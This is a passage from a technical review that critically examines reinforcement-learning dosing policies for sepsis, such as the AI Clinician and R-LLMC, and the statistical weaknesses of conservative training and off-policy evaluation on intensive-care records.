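If doctors always gave the same dose to the same kind of patient, this result would be trivial, since the dose could be predicted from the patient's condition. Park and colleagues therefore trained other networks to predict the doses. These did poorly, especially for fluids and for doses several hours ahead. So doctors did vary their doses for similar patients, but this had little visible effect on how sick the patients became. Park and colleagues suggest that for many patients a range of doses works about equally well.

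They call the results preliminary and offer other explanations. The networks may not have used the doses well, and filling in missing measurements may have made patients look more alike than they were. An average over all patients could also hide a strong effect in a small group, and a severity score 18 hours later is not the same as survival at 90 days.

Even so, the finding is a problem for any method that picks the highest estimate. Suppose one dose lowers mortality from 40 to 38 per cent, which would be a valuable improvement. By the usual sample-size formula, a randomised trial would need more than 9,000 patients per dose to detect this difference reliably. The AI Clinician's records hold a few hundred patient-steps for an average state, spread over 25 actions. If true differences are this small, most of the differences between the program's estimates within a state must be noise.

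### Where programs and doctors disagree

Critics often claim more broadly that learned policies differ most from doctors' decisions where data are scarcest. The best direct support comes from Raghu and colleagues, who split their results by severity. For patients with SOFA scores up to 15, doctors seldom gave vasopressors and the learned policy seldom recommended them. The policy's recommendations diverged from doctors' decisions at scores above 15, where there were very few data points.

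Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the program disagreed with doctors about both the sickest and the mildly ill patients. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both fluids and vasopressors, while the program rarely did. But for patients with SOFA scores below 5, the program was five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor. Intensive-care records include many patients with low scores, but few who were given a vasopressor.

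In one state in Ji and colleagues' replication, patients had nearly normal measurements apart from a slightly raised white cell count. The state occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor; they chose this 161 times. The program recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg per kg per minute, a combination doctors had chosen six times. One patient in this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were using diuretics to remove fluid. An earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and the recommended dose would probably have increased the risk of more.

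Six patients could have produced this by chance. If 95 per cent of patients in such a state survive whatever dose they get, the chance that all six survive is about 74 per cent, while the chance that all 161 survive is well below one in a thousand. When nearly all patients recover, rare doses are therefore more likely than common ones to have perfect survival records.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, deny that their program recommends doses "nearly never taken in real life". They report that in 513 of its 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. This is a fair answer to the claim that the program invents treatments. But in the other 237 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action 5 per cent of the time or less, and in a state of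 average size, 5 per cent is only about 13 patient-steps. Ji and colleagues found 15 states in their replication where doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 1 per cent of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues also checked the model behind the policy by simulating 2.5 million patient histories. Simulated mortality was 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in reality. But the simulated patients received treatments in the same proportions as real ones, so a dose that doctors gave six times in 632 hardly affects overall mortality. The two figures could therefore match even if the model is wrong about that dose.

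The critics' claim is also partly true by definition. When a program departs from what doctors usually do in a state, it recommends something they did less often, so there is less data about the recommended dose, whatever caused the disagreement. Comparing patients who have many close matches in the records with patients who have few would be more informative. Raghu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues instead grouped patients by SOFA score. Patients with very high scores are rare, but they are also sicker and their doctors treat them differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of severity. Although there is good evidence that programs recommend poorly supported doses, the evidence that they do so most for rare patients is weaker and consists mainly of results for the sickest.

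### More drug or less

Some programs recommend more drug than doctors give and others less, and one program can do both for different patients. Much of this could be explained by programs picking the treatment with the highest noisy estimate, which leads them to err towards whatever doctors seldom do. Doctors seldom give vasopressors to mildly ill patients or withhold them from the sickest, so these programs would tend to recommend too much for the first group and too little for the second. This matches the pattern that Lu and colleagues found. For neural networks, extrapolation may add to the underdosing of the sickest, because most patients who got no vasopressor were in better health and survived, and the network may predict the same result for people in severe shock.

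The same reasoning casts some doubt on the AI Clinician's best-known recommendation, the wider use of vasopressors. In the other hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, while the AI Clinician recommended them 30 per cent of the time. Part of that increase could be noise, because patients received no vasopressors the other 83 per cent of the time, and noise can only raise a dose of zero. A policy that chose among the 25 actions at random would give vasopressors 80 per cent of the time. The AI Clinician's rate is far closer to the doctors' rate than to that, and earlier vasopressors may turn out to be right for some patients.

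In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician has the opposite fault and learns to avoid treating very sick patients. They built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, with one-hour steps. They showed one patient whose mean blood pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour stretch while the program recommended no treatment. They blamed the avoidance partly on the way the program's evaluation weights past patients, but the original program uses those weights to score finished policies and choose between them, not to learn the doses. A more likely cause is the pattern that Gottesman and colleagues described, in which heavy treatment is associated with death and few untreated cases exist for comparison.

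Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing about the AI Clinician. They said outliers are always to be expected, and they found this patient strange because the doctors had tolerated a mean blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours while hardly changing the vasopressor dose, which suggests circumstances that the data don't show. These are good objections to using the example as evidence about the AI Clinician. But doctors will also see strange patients in practice, and the program would still recommend doses for them.

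They also argue that the AI Clinician can't have a general bias against treatment because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors on average. That rules out a bias across all patients, but the AI Clinician could still undertreat the sickest. Lu and colleagues' program recommended vasopressors far more freely than doctors did for the mildly ill, but it rarely recommended the high doses that doctors gave the sickest patients. Researchers would need to compare the AI Clinician's doses with the doctors' at each level of severity to find out whether it does the same.

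## What conservative training prevents and what it does not

Conservative training is meant to keep a program from recommending poorly supported doses, either by removing them from its options or by lowering their estimated values.

### A minimum number of cases

The AI Clinician excludes an action from a state if doctors chose it there fewer than five times. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues say this restricts the program to the best decisions "among the ones taken frequently by clinicians".

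The word "frequently" overstates how often doctors chose some of the recommended actions. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action in 5 per cent of cases or less, while picking at random among the 25 actions would give 4 per cent. The rule allows this because its threshold of five cases is only about 2 per cent of the cases in an average state.

Choudhary and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters by building their ICU-Sepsis simulator from the same records once with a threshold of 5 and once with 20. In those records, 77 per cent of patients survived.

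| Policy | Simulated survival, threshold 5 | Simulated survival, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of dose | 74% | 78% |
| Clinicians' policy | 77% | 78% |
| Best policy for the simulator | 96% | 88% |

The higher threshold removed about half of the best policy's apparent advantage over clinicians. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that with a threshold of 5, the policy exploited rare actions that had gone well by chance. This is plausible because if 77 per cent of patients survive whatever dose they get, all patients in a group of five will survive 27 per cent of the time, but all patients in a group of 20 only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Random choice did worse at the lower threshold, so the rare actions were not better on average, but the best policy picked the ones that looked good.

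The simulated histories were also oddly long, averaging 25 steps under the best policy at threshold 5, compared with 13 in the records. Choudhary and colleagues then removed permitted actions at random, 32 times for each policy. Results varied more in the simulator with the lower threshold, as one would expect if the policy depended on a few actions that looked good by chance.

A threshold of 20 patients does not ensure that the remaining advantage is real. With 20 patients and a mortality of 23 per cent, an estimated death rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the 88 per cent comes from the same records that the policy was optimised on. The simulator also replaces unsupported doses with well-recorded ones, so the harm that conservative training should prevent never occurs in the simulation.

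### Restricting actions and penalising values

Batch-constrained Q-learning replaces the fixed count with a relative one. A separate model estimates the clinicians' policy, $\hat{\pi}_b(a \mid s)$, which is the probability that doctors would choose action *a* in state *s*. The program then picks the action with the highest value among those that are common enough compared with the doctors' favourite:

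$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\hat{\pi}_b(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \hat{\pi}_b(a' \mid s)} > \tau$$

If doctors' most common action in a state has a probability of 40 per cent and τ is 0.3, the program can recommend only actions with a probability above 12 per cent. Training applies the same restriction when it calculates the value of the next step, so an inflated value for a rare dose can't spread to earlier decisions. Setting τ to 0 permits every action that doctors might take, while a τ close to 1 makes the program copy the doctors' most common action.

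Khakharova and colleagues used this method on 18,573 patient histories from MIMIC-III. All the policies they compared had the same restriction and differed only in how they represented the patient, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of the restriction.

Conservative Q-learning leaves all 25 actions available but adds a penalty to training. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, give the formula for continuous doses. With 25 separate actions it becomes

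$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

where $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the usual prediction error, the averages run over the records, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term in the bracket is large when any action has a high value, so training pushes high values down. The second term pushes the values of recorded actions back up. An action that doctors seldom chose gets the full downward push and very little of the upward one.

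For a simple table of values, one can solve this exactly. If *y* is the estimate without the penalty, *f* is the share of doctors' choices that went to the action, and *p* is the action's share of the sum of exponentials above, then

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a \mid s)}{f(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

In the earlier example, 200 patients got treatment A and five got B, with rewards rescaled to +1 and −1. Without a penalty, the estimated value of A is 0.20 and that of B is 0.60. With α at 0.05, A rises to 0.22 and B falls to −0.18, so the program picks A. With α at 0.01, B falls only to 0.39, and the program still picks B. We can't tell from the records which α is right, because that depends on whether B is really better.

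### Results on simulated patients

Wang and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on simulated sepsis patients, each a neural network fitted to one MIMIC-III patient's record. The treatment records for offline learning came from a policy instead of doctors. This policy had learned by trial and error on each patient's simulator, and it treated each simulated patient five times, with small random changes to the doses.

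The table compares ordinary deep Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and a "guarded" version with a further penalty. The penalty lowers the value of a combination of patient condition and dose if it lies more than half as far from the centre of the data as the farthest recorded combination. The results are average SOFA scores after 96 hours for ten test patients, where lower is better.

| Training method | Trained on the patient's own records | Trained on 100 other patients |
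|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 7.81 | 9.34 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 6.55 | 6.98 |
| Guarded conservative Q-learning | 5.82 | 7.06 |

Both conservative methods did better than ordinary deep Q-learning. Wang and colleagues also measured how far each policy departed from the recorded treatments when it had trained on the patient's own data. Deep Q-learning departed the most and the guarded method the least, so the penalties worked as intended.

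The guard helped mainly when the records came from the same patient. When the program had learned from other patients' records, the guarded method did no better than plain conservative Q-learning. This could be chance, since the test had ten patients and their scores varied by about a point. A second test, on 15 patients, showed a similar pattern. The guard improved the score by 0.92 points with the patient's own records and by 0.21 with other patients' records.

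### A patient unlike those in the records

There is a structural reason to expect this pattern. The frequency of a patient-and-dose combination in the records has two factors:

$$P(s,a) = P(s) \times \pi_b(a \mid s)$$

$P(s)$ is how common patients in state $s$ are, and $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is the share of them who received dose $a$. Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning mainly discourage doses for which this share is low. When patients in state $s$ are rare, $P(s)$ is small and there is little data on any dose.

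The formula for conservative Q-learning contains the share *f* but not the number of patients. For the same estimated values, 40 patients on A and one on B therefore lead to the same penalty as 200 on A and five on B.

The AI Clinician's minimum of five doesn't protect the 28-year-old woman with a failing liver, because the patients counted in her nearest state may all be unlike her.

Batch-constrained Q-learning uses a model of doctors' choices to estimate the probability of each of 25 doses for a given patient. It compares each dose with the most common one, which always passes, so every patient has at least one permitted dose, however unusual the patient is. The program then ranks the permitted doses by values it learned from other patients. If those patients responded to fluids differently from a rare patient, the ranking can be wrong for that patient even though every permitted dose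 is common.

Conservative Q-learning adjusts its estimates of each action's value on recorded patients, and its network extrapolates those estimates to a rare patient. An action with a low estimated value for the recorded patients will probably have a low one for the rare patient too. This makes the model less likely to recommend a bizarre dose, but it doesn't show that the dose it recommends suits the rare patient.

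The guard in Wang and colleagues' benchmark does consider the patient's condition. But if her condition alone puts her beyond the limit, the guard penalizes every dose, which gives the program little help in choosing among them. A doctor who sees only the final dose gets no warning that the patient is beyond the limit. None of these methods has an option to withhold a recommendation.

### A language model that proposes and a critic that chooses

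*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes R-LLMC, a system that comes closer to checking for unfamiliar cases. A language model trained on 4,043 MIMIC-III patients proposes eight doses, some of which may be repeats, and a critic produces two estimates of each dose's value. R-LLMC gives priority to doses whose two estimates are close, because the estimates tend to diverge where data are scarce, and then selects the one with the highest estimated value.

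If the two estimates diverge too far on all eight proposals, R-LLMC drops the check and ranks all eight anyway. This could easily happen with an unfamiliar patient, so R-LLMC may drop the check when it is most needed. The two estimates can also be close but both wrong, since they are trained on the same records. The paper describes the check as a preference among candidates, not a safety constraint, and says the gap between the estimates is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

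On 500 held-out patients, R-LLMC had an estimated value of 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians' policy, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was 0.214 (95 per cent interval 0.091 to 0.300). Test patients had nearly ten treatment steps on average, so even a policy that saved everyone would score only about 0.92 after discounting. Taken literally, the estimate implies that better dosing would prevent most of the deaths in a group where 15 per cent died.

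That number is based on little data. The evaluation gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles the policy's, and its effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, so the weighted records carried about as much information as two patients. A second method, which uses a fitted model of values instead of weights, estimated the difference at about 0.12. At a hospital in Beijing, with 571 patients and a simplified choice among five vasopressor levels, the difference was 0.058 and its interval included zero. The researchers left the language model unchanged there but retrained the critic on local patients.

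R-LLMC also departed from recorded care more than its design suggests. In 47 per cent of the test patients' treatment steps, its probability of giving the recorded dose differed from clinicians' estimated probability by more than a factor of 20. The figure was 92 per cent for the critic alone, which could choose any of the 25 actions. Proposing doses first therefore made large departures from practice less common but did not prevent them.

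R-LLMC makes rare doses less likely but does not exclude them. If the language model gives a dose a probability of 2.4 per cent, the share of patients who got treatment B in the earlier example, the dose has about an 18 per cent chance of appearing among eight proposals. If the critic ranks it highest, R-LLMC recommends it whenever it appears, so two runs for the same patient can give different recommendations.

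### Normal care as a limit

The case for conservative training is that doctors' usual choices are a reasonable starting point. Doctors see things that never enter the database, and they seldom repeat a plainly dangerous treatment. If a program recommends only common doses, its mistakes will mostly resemble treatments that doctors already give.

A common dose can still be wrong for an individual patient. An illustration of R-LLMC's interface shows a recommendation to continue high-volume fluid for a patient who had stable blood pressure and normal lactate and had already received a great deal of fluid. The reviewer shown lowers the dose. The original recommendation may not have been unusual compared with the records, since doctors often give large volumes of fluid.

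The same restriction limits what a program can improve. Komorowski and colleagues argue that doctors often give too much fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, and that this may harm patients in the long run. If they are right, a program that stays close to recorded practice will repeat much of the error. It could still recommend the more cautious doses that some doctors already use, but it couldn't find a better treatment that almost nobody has tried.

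Komorowski and colleagues defend the AI Clinician's safety by pointing out that it chooses among frequent decisions, yet in the same reply they say that algorithms may find treatment patterns "that are new or infrequent". A program can do both to some extent, for example by recommending a fairly common low dose of vasopressor for more patients.

The simulated trials don't establish how much improvement conservative training prevents. In Wang and colleagues' sepsis test, none of the offline methods matched the policy that had produced the records, which reached an average SOFA score of 5.16. But that policy had practised on each patient's own simulator, which no doctor can do, so it left little room for improvement. In a separate test on simulated patients with low blood pressure, the guarded method kept pressure at 65 mm Hg or higher 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for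 the policy trained by trial and error. That gain could easily be due to chance, because the test included only ten patients and they differed greatly.

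## Estimating a policy's value from past patients

Researchers can test a policy repeatedly on simulated patients, but testing it on real patients requires a clinical trial. Before a trial, they use records of past patients whose doctors chose the treatment themselves to estimate how well the policy would have done. This method, called off-policy evaluation, produced the AI Clinician's published value of 84.5.

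### Reweighting past patients

The most common method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients who got the treatment the policy recommends. Suppose doctors gave norepinephrine to 20 of 100 patients in some state and fluid alone to the other 80, and the learned policy would give norepinephrine to everyone. Only the outcomes of the 20 show how the policy would turn out. Each of them gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, to stand in for five patients, and the other 80 get a weight of zero.

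A full history contains many such choices. Its probability is a long product with two factors for each step: the probability that the patient gets a certain treatment, and the probability that the patient then responds in a certain way. The response depends on the patient's state and the treatment but not on who chose the treatment, so the response factors are the same under both policies. They cancel when one divides the history's probability under the learned policy π by its probability under the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$. Only the treatment choices remain:

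$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If $G_i$ is the return of patient *i*, the simplest estimate of the policy's value is the average of $w_i G_i$ over all patients. This estimate is right on average, but a single patient can make it very inaccurate. Suppose doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, and one patient got it at all 14 steps. That patient's weight is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Among the 3,417 patients in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III test set, one such survivor would add about 420 points to the estimate, when the highest possible value is 100. When Gottesman and colleagues tried estimates of this kind on sepsis records, the results varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the range of possible values.

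Komorowski and colleagues therefore used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This estimate always stays within the range of the patients' actual returns, but it is biased when few patients count toward it. With only one patient, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that patient's return, whatever the policy recommends. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged the bias and accepted it because it disappears as the number of patients grows. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies the same method to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV.

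The clinicians' probabilities in the denominator are estimates, and errors in them multiply from step to step. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) evaluates a replication of the AI Clinician using comparisons with typical cases, which makes it easier to see what kinds of patients an estimate depends on.

### How few patients count

The AI Clinician recommends one dose per state, so a patient who got a different dose even once would have a weight of zero. To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy for the evaluation. They assumed that it gives the recommended dose 99 per cent of the time and any of the others a total of 1 per cent of the time. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) spells out the usual form, which with 25 actions is

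$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 0.99 & \text{if } a \text{ is the recommended dose} \\ 0.01/24 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The softening keeps every patient in the calculation but gives most of them very little influence. If doctors are equally likely to give either dose, a mismatch at one step makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, and two mismatches make it more than five million times smaller.

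So the estimate depends mainly on the few patients whose treatment matched the policy at nearly every step. If doctors and the policy agreed half the time at each step, independently, a test set of 3,417 14-step histories would contain an average of 3,417 × 0.5¹⁴, or about 0.2, that match throughout. Four out of five such test sets would contain no full match, and in the rest, one patient would probably dominate the result. In reality, agreement clusters in certain patients, since a stable patient who needs neither drug can match at every step. Histories also differ in length, and short ones match more easily.

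Gottesman and colleagues counted the matches for policies they had learned from 750 patient states. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight. These patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 time steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients throughout their stays, which averaged six steps.

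A count of matching patients is still too generous, because their weights can be very unequal. The effective sample size corrects for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Three patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 3, but if their weights are 10, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is only 1.4. By this formula, the effective sample size for Gottesman and colleagues' policies cannot exceed 25. In the evaluation of R-LLMC, one patient had two thirds of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500.

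Bootstrapping, which resamples the patients, does not solve this. Komorowski and colleagues drew 2,000 samples, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* uses 10,000, but no resample can contain a patient who isn't in the data. If five patients have nearly all the weight, and they come from a group where 16.4 per cent die, there is a 41 per cent chance that all five survived. If they did, almost every resample will give a very high value, and the bootstrap interval will be narrow.

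For the same reason, off-policy evaluation rarely reveals a bad recommendation for a rare patient. If no doctor gave the recommended dose to anyone like the 28-year-old woman with a failing liver, patients like her have almost no weight in the estimate. Even a perfect estimate of the policy's average value would barely reflect the harm. If one patient in a thousand were like her, and the policy raised these patients' mortality from 20 to 100 per cent, its value would fall by about 0.14 points on the AI Clinician's scale. The middle half of the AI Clinician's bootstrap estimates spans 3.4 points.

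### The mortality behind a value of 84.5

Gottesman and colleagues give an approximation that converts a value into a death rate. With rewards of +100 and −100, a discount factor γ, an average history of $\bar{T}$ steps and a mortality of *m*,

$$V \approx \gamma^{\bar{T}}\,(100 - 200\,m)$$

They used it to check one of their own estimates. With their discount factor of 0.95 and 13 steps, a policy with no deaths would score about 51. Using their fitted model of patients, they estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require both no deaths and much shorter stays.

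For the AI Clinician, the discount factor is 0.99, and Komorowski and colleagues report an average of 14.42 steps in MIMIC-III. The first factor is then 0.865, and the published values convert as follows:

| | Estimated value | Implied mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' policy | 56.9 | 17.1% |
| AI Clinician | 84.5 | 1.2% |

Observed hospital mortality in the test cohort was 16.4 per cent, so the conversion works well for the clinicians.

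The AI Clinician's implied mortality of 1.2 per cent is calculated from published numbers. The calculation assumes that the average history length in MIMIC-III also holds in the test hospitals, that survivors and non-survivors have histories of similar length, and that the learned policy would not change how long patients stay. Discounting by one step fewer, as the AI Clinician's formula does, gives 1.6 per cent. If every patient had the maximum of 18 steps, the implied mortality would be slightly below zero. No reasonable set of assumptions brings the figure near the mortality of any real group of sepsis patients this large.

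Picking the best of 500 models cannot explain the high value, because the researchers picked the model using MIMIC-III and calculated the 84.5 on patients from other hospitals. A more likely cause is that a few survivors had most of the weight. The middle half of the bootstrap estimates runs from 84.3 to 87.7, and survivors with 14 to 18 steps have returns between 84.3 and 87.8. A near match like this is expected if a few long-stay survivors had most of the weight in most resamples, but it could also be a coincidence.

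Reporting a death rate instead of a value makes such estimates easier to judge. Lee (2025) estimated that a learned policy for loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, would lower mortality by 1.6 percentage points, to 2.2 per cent.

### The 2019 dispute

The most public argument about the AI Clinician's evaluation began with a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluid or vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues had scored this policy for comparison, and Jeter and colleagues pointed out that it scored higher than the clinicians' policy in most of the 500 models. They asked how it could be better not to treat septic patients at all, and concluded that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

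Komorowski and colleagues replied that the comparison was invalid. They correctly explained that when weighted importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy, it discards patients who received any drug, so it scores the policy on the healthiest patients only. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect in 2018, in a paper that Komorowski co-wrote. By one of their estimates, never treating anyone scored better than every other policy. In principle, the weights should correct for this, because an untreated patient in a severe state is rare and so gets a large weight. But if every patient in that state was treated, there are no untreated patients to weight, and the estimate leaves out the severe cases.

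However, the explanation supports Jeter and colleagues' main point, because it shows that the method used to score the AI Clinician can give a high score to a policy that would kill people. They argued that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but if the AI Clinician would have chosen other doses, the death hardly affects its score.

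Komorowski and colleagues denied that their scoring was biased towards healthy, untreated patients. One of their two reasons was that a strong bias would make the AI Clinician mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. But they used the weights only to score finished policies, so the recommended doses cannot show whether the scoring is biased.

The other argument was that the clinicians' policy resembles the zero-drug policy more than the AI Clinician does, yet scored lowest of the three. This is also inconclusive, because when researchers score the clinicians' policy on the clinicians' own patients, every weight is 1 and no patient drops out, however similar the policy is to giving no drugs. The bias arises only for policies that differ from what doctors did. It is probably weaker for the AI Clinician than for the zero-drug policy, because some treated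 patients match the AI Clinician's recommendations, but the reply gives no evidence that it is absent. The short stays of the matching patients in Gottesman and colleagues' data suggest it is present, although those patients were matched to a different learned policy.

Komorowski and colleagues have the better case on the replication. Jeter and colleagues asked for the original code in October 2018 and built their own version while they waited. They limited it to 5,366 patients who received both drugs, to be sure that every patient needed treatment, and 40 per cent of this group died. Komorowski and colleagues objected that when to start a drug is one of the hardest decisions, and that this group leaves out the patients who show when not to start one. Because the replication used different patients and a different model, it can't show that the AI Clinician's results are irreproducible.

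The same objection applies to Jeter and colleagues' example of a patient with persistently low blood pressure, but not to the zero-drug result, which came from the AI Clinician's own published figures.

### Mortality and distance from the recommended dose

Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest where the dose given matched the recommended dose, a result that doesn't depend on weights. For each patient, they subtracted the recommended dose from the dose given, averaged the difference over time, and plotted it against mortality, which gave a rough U shape.

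Gottesman and colleagues drew such plots for a learned policy, a policy that picks doses at random, and one that never treats anyone. All three showed the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable, so this shape is not evidence that a policy is better than random.

The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between the recommended dose and the given dose is just what the patient got. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so mortality rises with the distance from zero. The learned policy's plot looks similar because most of the dose levels are small. The AI Clinician's middle fluid level is 50 to 180 ml, while its plot extends to 1,200 ml on either side. Subtracting such a small amount hardly moves a patient along the axis. Unless the policy recommends the highest level, the plot mostly shows how much treatment patients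 received.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over time adds another problem, because a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as having received the recommended dose. Jeter and colleagues noticed that the fluid curves also differ between the databases. In MIMIC-III, patients who got 1.2 litres less than recommended had nearly double the mortality, while in the other hospitals the shortfall made no visible difference. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this discrepancy partly to noise in the smaller MIMIC-III test set and partly to real uncertainty about whether restricting fluid does harm.

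*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) replaces the plot with a regression of patients' outcomes on the distance between recommended and actual doses. Unlike a plot, a regression can adjust for recorded differences in severity, but it can't adjust for anything missing from the records. One outcome in the paper is treatment burden, the average amount of fluid and vasopressor per time step. A policy looks good on this outcome if patients whose doses were further from its recommendations had a higher burden. A policy that never treats anyone would pass this test, because the distance from its recommendations is the amount of treatment. Running the same regression on a random policy and a no-treatment policy would show how easily a bad policy can get a good result.

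### Using a fitted model instead of weights

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights altogether. It trains a network to predict the value of each dose, assuming that the team follows the learned policy afterwards. The training target is

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a')$$

This resembles the target for a deep Q-network, but it averages the values of the doses that the policy would give next instead of taking the highest value. Once the network is trained, the policy's estimated value is the network's average prediction over patients' starting states.

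Fitted Q-evaluation trains a network on every patient-step, so its estimate doesn't depend on the few patients whose treatment matched the policy. But when the policy recommends a dose that doctors rarely gave, the network has to extrapolate. If it learns from the same records as the policy, it may also repeat the errors that made the policy prefer that dose. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, the evaluation networks learned from the training patients. The 500 test patients contributed only their starting states, so whether they survived had no effect on the estimate.

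A doubly robust estimate adds the outcomes back in. It starts from the fitted model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors on actual patients. For a single decision, with weights $\tilde{w}_i$ that add up to 1,

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{V}(s_i) + \sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,\big[G_i - \hat{Q}(s_i, a_i)\big]$$

With enough data, this estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. With an effective sample size near one, that protection disappears. Suppose the model predicts a value of 60 for the recommended dose and one patient has all the weight. If that patient survives, the estimate is 60 + (100 − 60) = 100. If the patient dies, it is 60 + (−100 − 60) = −100. In both cases the model's prediction cancels out, and the estimate is just that patient's outcome.

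The paper on R-LLMC also evaluated several simpler policies on the same 500 test patients. Values again run from −1 to 1, and a policy that saved every patient would score about 0.92.

| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Doubly robust | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that imitates clinicians | 0.58 | −0.48 | 2.5 |
| The same network, with R-LLMC's method of choosing among its proposals | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
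| Critic alone, always picking the highest value | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| Critic alone, picking high values more often | 0.62 | 1.14 | 2.7 |

The doubly robust estimate in the last row is above 1, which no real policy can achieve. The network in the first row was trained to copy the doctors, so it should score about as well as they did. Its estimated score of −0.48 corresponds to about three in four patients dying, but only 15 per cent of the group died. The interval for that estimate, from −0.82 to 0.90, covers nearly every possible result.

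That network's effective sample size is tiny, even though the network seldom departs far from the doctors at any single step, because small differences compound. If the network assigns one patient's recorded doses 20 per cent more probability than the clinicians' policy does at each step, and another patient's doses 20 per cent less, the first patient's weight after ten steps is 58 times the second's.

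Fitted Q-evaluation gives more believable numbers in this table, and its interval for the imitating network is narrow (0.57 to 0.60). But the interval treats the fitted networks as fixed, so it leaves out the error most likely to matter, a wrong prediction for rare doses. The two methods also rank the policies differently, with the last policy in the table first by the doubly robust estimate and third by fitted Q-evaluation.

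The researchers treat agreement between the two methods as more informative than either one alone, but this evidence is weakened because the doubly robust estimate includes the fitted model's predictions and can inherit their errors. In a comparison by Gottesman and colleagues, a doubly robust estimate rated the learned policy above the doctors', with a fairly narrow range. When they estimated the same values without a model, the ranges were wider and the advantage disappeared. They attributed the difference to the model, which overestimated the learned policy's value.

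*Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for sequences of treatment decisions, found that random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones, depending on the evaluation method and the reward. A random policy is therefore a useful control for any of these methods, as it was for the dose plots.

Researchers can also test the policy on simulated patients, using a model of how patients respond to treatment. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with such a simulator, notes that this avoids the instability of the weights but makes the result depend on the simulator's accuracy. The paper considers neither method sufficient alone and regards agreement between them as stronger evidence. This is reasonable when the two methods have different sources of error. But a simulator fitted to the same records has no more information about doses that doctors hardly ever gave,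 so agreement adds little evidence about those doses, which most need checking.

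## Unobserved confounding in intensive-care records

An **unobserved confounder** is something missing from the data that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. More records don't correct the error it causes, although they would gradually correct many of the odd recommendations described so far, which come from small numbers. In confounding by severity, for example, doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look likely to die, and the database doesn't contain what the doctors saw. Patients who got the drug will have died more often, so a program may learn to avoid it. Weighted estimates, fitted models and simulators can all reproduce this error because they start from the same incomplete records.

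### What the database lacks

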